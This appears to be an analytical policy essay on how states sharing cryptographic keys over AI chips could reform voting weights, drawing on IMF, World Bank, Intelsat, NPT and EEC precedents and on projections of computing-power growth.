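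Members could copy the IMF's practice of raising some weights instead of cutting others. In the earlier example of a yearly update, A's share was due to fall from 40% to 33%. The members could leave A with 40 votes and give B 21, C 30, D 17 and E 13, for a total of 121. A would have 33.1%, and every other member would have more votes than before. A's government might find this easier to defend at home than a cut of seven votes. A would still have to sign the new list, because a 75% threshold would require 91 votes and the others would have only 81.

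The rule for the NAB could help when a small member doesn't respond. If E didn't answer the offer of three more votes, the list could keep E at 10 and give the others their new weights. The rule fails when the silent member was due to lose votes, because that member wants to keep its current weight.

Other parts of the IMF record are less relevant because a quota determines how much money a member commits as well as how many votes it gets. Congress can object that a larger quota exposes taxpayers to losses, and budget officials can disagree about how large those losses might be. A key list commits no funds, so a chip arrangement would avoid that dispute. But it would also lack a check on demands for more votes, because IMF members have to pay for larger quotas.

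The nearest equivalent to a lender's risk is the harm a state could suffer from the rules. If state A hosts most of the governed chips, an ordinary update can do more damage to A than to any other state. A can then argue that it needs a veto for the same reason a lender does, though this argument weakens if the chips move elsewhere.

The IMF can also borrow when its quotas stop growing, but votes on a chip have no such substitute. C could persuade B to vote as C asks, but B could change its mind at the next update.

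A chip arrangement could keep working while reform waits, since the members could sign ordinary updates with 60 votes under the old weights. But the IMF does not lose control of its existing loans when China has too few votes, and China has stayed a member. A chip producer that found its weight too low could build chips without the members' keys. (The IMF has had milder pressure from rival institutions, which give underweighted members somewhere else to take their money.)

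The same delay would also be more serious here because the AI chip industry changes so quickly. The 2010 reform waited just over five years for approval. If the computing power of newly sold AI chips kept doubling every nine months, as Epoch AI estimates it does now, the computing power sold each year would grow about a hundredfold over that time. By the time A agreed to sign, the new weights would be based on chips that supplied only a small fraction of total computing power.

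## What loosens a founder's hold, and what does each remedy cost?

Founders that can block reform are more likely to give way when the other members could manage without them. A treaty can also weaken a founder's hold in advance, for instance with an expiry date or a formula that applies if talks fail. Each of these clauses has a drawback, usually that it gives some member a new reason to stall.

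### Why votes moved faster at the World Bank

In *Renegotiating the World Order*, the political scientist Phillip Lipscy attributes slow reform to poor *outside options*, meaning unhappy members have no good alternative to the institution. He contrasts development aid with rescue lending. Many kinds of donors can give aid effectively, so a state that dislikes its position in one aid organisation can send its money elsewhere. Financial crises favour a single worldwide lender that can monitor every country, raise money at short notice, and provide political cover for unpopular loan conditions. Few members could credibly threaten to leave such a lender, so it can delay reform and remain important.

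Lipscy (2015), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, tested this by comparing the IMF with the World Bank, which lends mainly for development. The two have the same members and, in Lipscy's account, the same internal rules, so any difference in how fast they reform should come from the difference in their work. The outcomes differed sharply, as the theory predicts. In the early 1980s, for example, Japan campaigned at both institutions for more votes, more staff posts and more respect for its ideas about development. It threatened to withhold money from both but, Lipscy reports, achieved its aims much faster at the World Bank.

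However, increasing the World Bank's capital takes three-quarters of the votes, while changing IMF quotas takes 85%. By the 1980s, the United States could block a quota change alone but not a capital increase. The lower threshold may therefore explain some of the World Bank's faster reform. But each World Bank member also has the right to buy enough new shares to keep its percentage, which makes reform harder.

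Competition has not kept the World Bank's votes up to date either. *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025), an article by the campaign group Bretton Woods Project, lists China, India, the United States and Britain among the members with fewer votes than the Bank's formula would give them. Japan is now among those with more, so it could lose votes in the next reform.

Threats to leave can also fail. In 1926, Brazil and Spain demanded permanent seats on the League of Nations Council because Germany was about to get one. The Council offered them a lesser kind of seat. Spain stayed, but Brazil left for good. The United States withdrew from UNESCO in the 1980s after failing to win more say for the countries that paid most of its budget. According to Lipscy, serious reform began only in 1999, and the United States stayed away for nearly 20 years.

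At Intelsat, better outside options came too late to help the Europeans bargain. Forethought recounts that in the early 1960s European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but realised they lacked the technology and settled for the best terms they could get. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001. This fits Lipscy's view, reported in Stanford APARC's *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, that institutions facing competition tend either to adjust or to collapse.

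A shared key arrangement would at first resemble the IMF more than the World Bank. It works best if it covers nearly all computing power, and members would have few other sources of advanced chips. The main one is Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts Huawei at roughly 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, and its share of computing power was smaller. If a second source grew large enough to compete, a founder would find it much harder to refuse reform.

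### How quickly an old key loses its reach

A founder's veto covers only the chips that trust the key or list on which the founder has votes. If manufacturers put a different list in new chips, the veto applies to a shrinking share of the world's computing power. If installed computing power doubles every year, chips shipped before today will make up at most half of the total after one year and an eighth after three.

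Recent growth has been faster than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's total tripled in 2025 and projects similar growth in 2026. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) gives a lower figure for computing capacity, 2.6 times in a year. Juniewicz and You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), put growth in new sales at about 2.5 times a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total will eventually grow at the same rate.

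Chip lifetime also matters. Suppose that total sales to date grow by a factor *g* every year and that each chip runs for *L* years. The chips running *t* years from now will be those sold in the *L* years before that date. The proportion of them sold before today is

(*g*⁻ᵗ − *g*⁻ᴸ) / (1 − *g*⁻ᴸ)

as long as *t* is less than *L*. If chips never wear out, this is simply *g*⁻ᵗ. The table shows the results, together with a case in which sales grow by 2.5 times a year until today and then stay at the past year's level.

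| Growth | Chip lifetime | Old chips' share after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total doubles every year | unlimited | 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Total grows 2.5 times a year | unlimited | 40% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Total grows 2.5 times a year | 4 years | 38% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Total triples every year | unlimited | 33% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Yearly sales stop growing | unlimited | 63% | 36% | 25% |
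| Yearly sales stop growing | 4 years | 61% | 25% | 0% |

While sales grow this fast, chip lifetime makes little difference because few chips are old. It matters more if sales level off. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that sales grew about sixfold in 2023, so growth has already slowed, but they find that any further slowdown since 2024 is not statistically significant. Epoch AI warns that annual spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion and may not keep rising so quickly.

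Installation delays slightly postpone the old key's decline. If new chips start running three months after their sale, the old chips' share is about 50% after one year instead of 40%, and 8% after three years instead of 6.4%.

The old key's hold on the most advanced AI models would probably weaken first. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Chips are still widely used for other work after that, so a founder might control many of the chips that run AI models but almost none of those that train the newest ones.

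### Who could introduce a rival key?

None of this hurts the founder if new chips keep using the old list, because its veto then extends to each new chip. So whoever decides which list goes into new chips has the leverage.

In the example scheme, suppose C wants more votes and A refuses. If B, C, D and E make the chips, they can put a new list with their preferred weights in new chips. Their 60 votes on the old list also let them keep signing ordinary updates for older chips. At the current growth rate, A's veto would cover about 6% of computing power after three years. A might well agree to a compromise before then.

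If A makes the chips, it can use the same threat against the others. It could give new chips a list that grants it most of the votes, leaving the other members with their 60 votes on a shrinking share of the hardware. Outside options shift influence towards the members that have them, who may already have too much. For now, the United States would need Taiwan's factories to carry out this threat, and Taiwan would need American chip designs.

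If both sides can make chips, the arrangement may split. Suppose each side makes half of all new chips, with A using the old list and the other four using a new one. After three years, chips with the old list would have about 53% of the computing power and chips with the new list 47%. If one side then limited the size of training runs, the other could keep training larger models. Each side would therefore have a reason to loosen its rules to avoid falling behind.

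The two groups could reunite by signing the same new list under both sets of rules. But they would first have to agree on its voting weights, the issue that divided them.

### Letting the key expire

If an arrangement has an expiry date, a founder has to win renewal instead of just blocking reform. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed time. States without nuclear weapons used that decision in 1995 to win promises on disarmament, including a goal of completing a treaty against nuclear tests by 1996. The members then extended the treaty indefinitely, so those states could not use the threat of expiry again.

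The members' legal mandate or the key list on the chips could expire. If only the mandate expires, the chips will still accept the old holders' signatures, so A will lose little. If the list expires, the treaty has to specify what the chips do next.

| After the list expires, chips | Who has most reason to stall | What a failed renewal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop working | A member with few governed chips, or with other chips that carry no key | Data centres shut down |
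| Run without rules | The member that the rules restrict most | All the limits disappear at once |
| Keep the last rules and weights | The member that the last rules or weights favour | Outdated rules and weights continue |

Stopping the chips puts the most pressure on a founder that hosts many of them. In the earlier example of a yearly update, A has 37% of the computing power and E has 8%, so A would lose far more than E. But if A had secretly kept a large stock of chips that run without keys, it could let the deadline pass while its rivals' data centres shut down. The chips could instead slow by a few per cent each month, giving the members time to settle. But members with few chips could still wait with little loss.

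Letting the chips run without rules when the list expires is the worst choice for an arrangement meant to prevent a race, because the member with the most ambitious training plans can remove the limits just by refusing to renew the list.

Keeping the last rules is safest for the chips' users, but it partly defeats the purpose of expiry because A can hold on to its 40 votes by doing nothing. The members could avoid this by keeping the rules and changing only the weights, which they would need to agree on in advance.

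### Setting a date for new talks

A treaty can instead require new talks by a certain date. The United States accepted this at Intelsat in exchange for quick and favourable initial terms. Its share of the votes did eventually fall, although the new agreement took effect three years late. According to Forethought, a compromise proposal from Japan and Australia helped to finish the negotiations, as did allowing a two-thirds majority at the final conference to amend the parts still in dispute.

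The United Nations had less success. Its Charter put a proposal for a review conference on the agenda of the General Assembly's tenth annual session. In 1955, the Assembly agreed to hold a conference at a suitable time but set no date, and the conference has never taken place.

A chip treaty would therefore need to name the date, the majority that could approve new terms, and what happens if no proposal wins that majority. Without that last provision, A could attend every meeting and refuse every proposal.

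The interval between talks would also have to be short. If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will be about six times as large after two years. But with talks every two years, members would hardly finish one round before preparing for the next. They would also have a reason to build more data centres before each deadline if more computing power was likely to win them votes.

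### Agreeing on a default formula

The US Congress could not agree on how to redistribute seats in the House of Representatives after the 1920 census, when many rural states stood to lose them. In 1929 it passed a law that made redistribution automatic after each later census unless Congress chose another plan. States that were losing seats now needed a majority to stop the change, whereas before they had only needed to prevent a majority from approving it. After the 1930 census, California went from 11 seats to 20.

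A shared key arrangement could reverse the burden in the same way. If the members failed to agree by the deadline, the chips would switch to the formula's weights, which in the yearly update gave A 33 votes and C 25. A could no longer keep its 40 votes by refusing to sign. The treaty could also count a member's failure to respond as acceptance of the default, much as the IMF can go ahead without a small lender that never replies.

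The formula would strongly influence the talks even if nobody ever applied it. C would have little reason to accept fewer than 25 votes, and A would resist accepting fewer than 33. The hardest negotiations would therefore happen at the founding, when A would have to approve the formula. A might refuse to join if it expected to lose votes under the formula.

The chips would still depend on a statistics office for the figures, but only if talks failed. The founders could avoid that dependence by writing fixed default weights into the first list, though those weights might fit conditions five years later no better than the original ones.

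### Reserving votes for later members

Reserved votes let newcomers in without the founders having to agree each time on how much to give up. MacAskill's plan reserves 23% of the project's equity for this. The World Bank has considered a related method for its existing members. A paper for the Development Committee (2026), a group of ministers that advises the Bank, describes simulations in which the Bank gives unallocated shares to chosen countries. Other simulations involve issuing new shares or increasing the basic votes that help small members. According to the paper, frequent small adjustments keep the mismatch from growing and becoming harder to fix.

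In the example scheme, reserving 20 votes for newcomers would leave A's veto intact. The founders would have to reserve 60 to remove it. The newcomers would then hold 60 of 160 votes, enough to block a rule change if they voted together, and the founders might not yet know which states they would be.

Selling the reserved votes would favour rich countries. Druschke and Nievas (2026), in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, find that, relative to the size of their economies, low-income countries pay 26 times as much for an IMF vote as rich countries do. High-income countries hold 70% of the votes. The members of a chip arrangement could instead give reserved votes to states that meet a condition, such as putting the members' keys in all their new chips. But the members would have to set that condition before they knew which countries would become important producers.

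### Phasing out a founder's veto

The founders could also write a timetable into the key list. Suppose A gives up three votes a year, which go to the other members. After five years A has 25 votes and the others have 75, just enough to change the rules without A. The chips could store the whole timetable in the first list, so A would not have to sign anything later, but the chips would again need a clock that their owners can't set back.

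The European Economic Community's founding treaty scheduled a move to majority voting on more subjects in January 1966, which would have ended each government's veto over them. France under Charles de Gaulle began boycotting Council meetings in mid-1965, partly to prevent this. The boycott ended in January 1966 with the Luxembourg Compromise, in which France maintained that members should keep talking until they all agreed whenever a very important interest was at stake. The treaty did not change, but governments relied on this informal veto into the 1980s.

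A boycott would not stop a timetable already stored on the chips. The other members have 60 votes at the start and more each year, so they could keep signing ordinary updates without A. But France succeeded because its partners did not want to continue without it. If A made most of the chips, it would have the same advantage and could demand that new chips carry a list with no timetable.

The timetable could also end A's veto too early. After five years the others could rewrite the rules without A's consent, even though A might still host most of the governed chips. Changing the timetable before then would take 75 votes, and C and D could block the change with their combined 30. The members could instead let A keep its veto until its share of computing power fell below 25%, but this would give A another reason to build data centres.

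A might accept a timetable in return for more votes at the beginning. If it started with 45 votes instead of 40, the other members would have 55, so A could block ordinary updates as well as rule changes. If it then gave up three votes a year, it would lose its veto over ordinary updates after two years and its veto over rule changes after seven.
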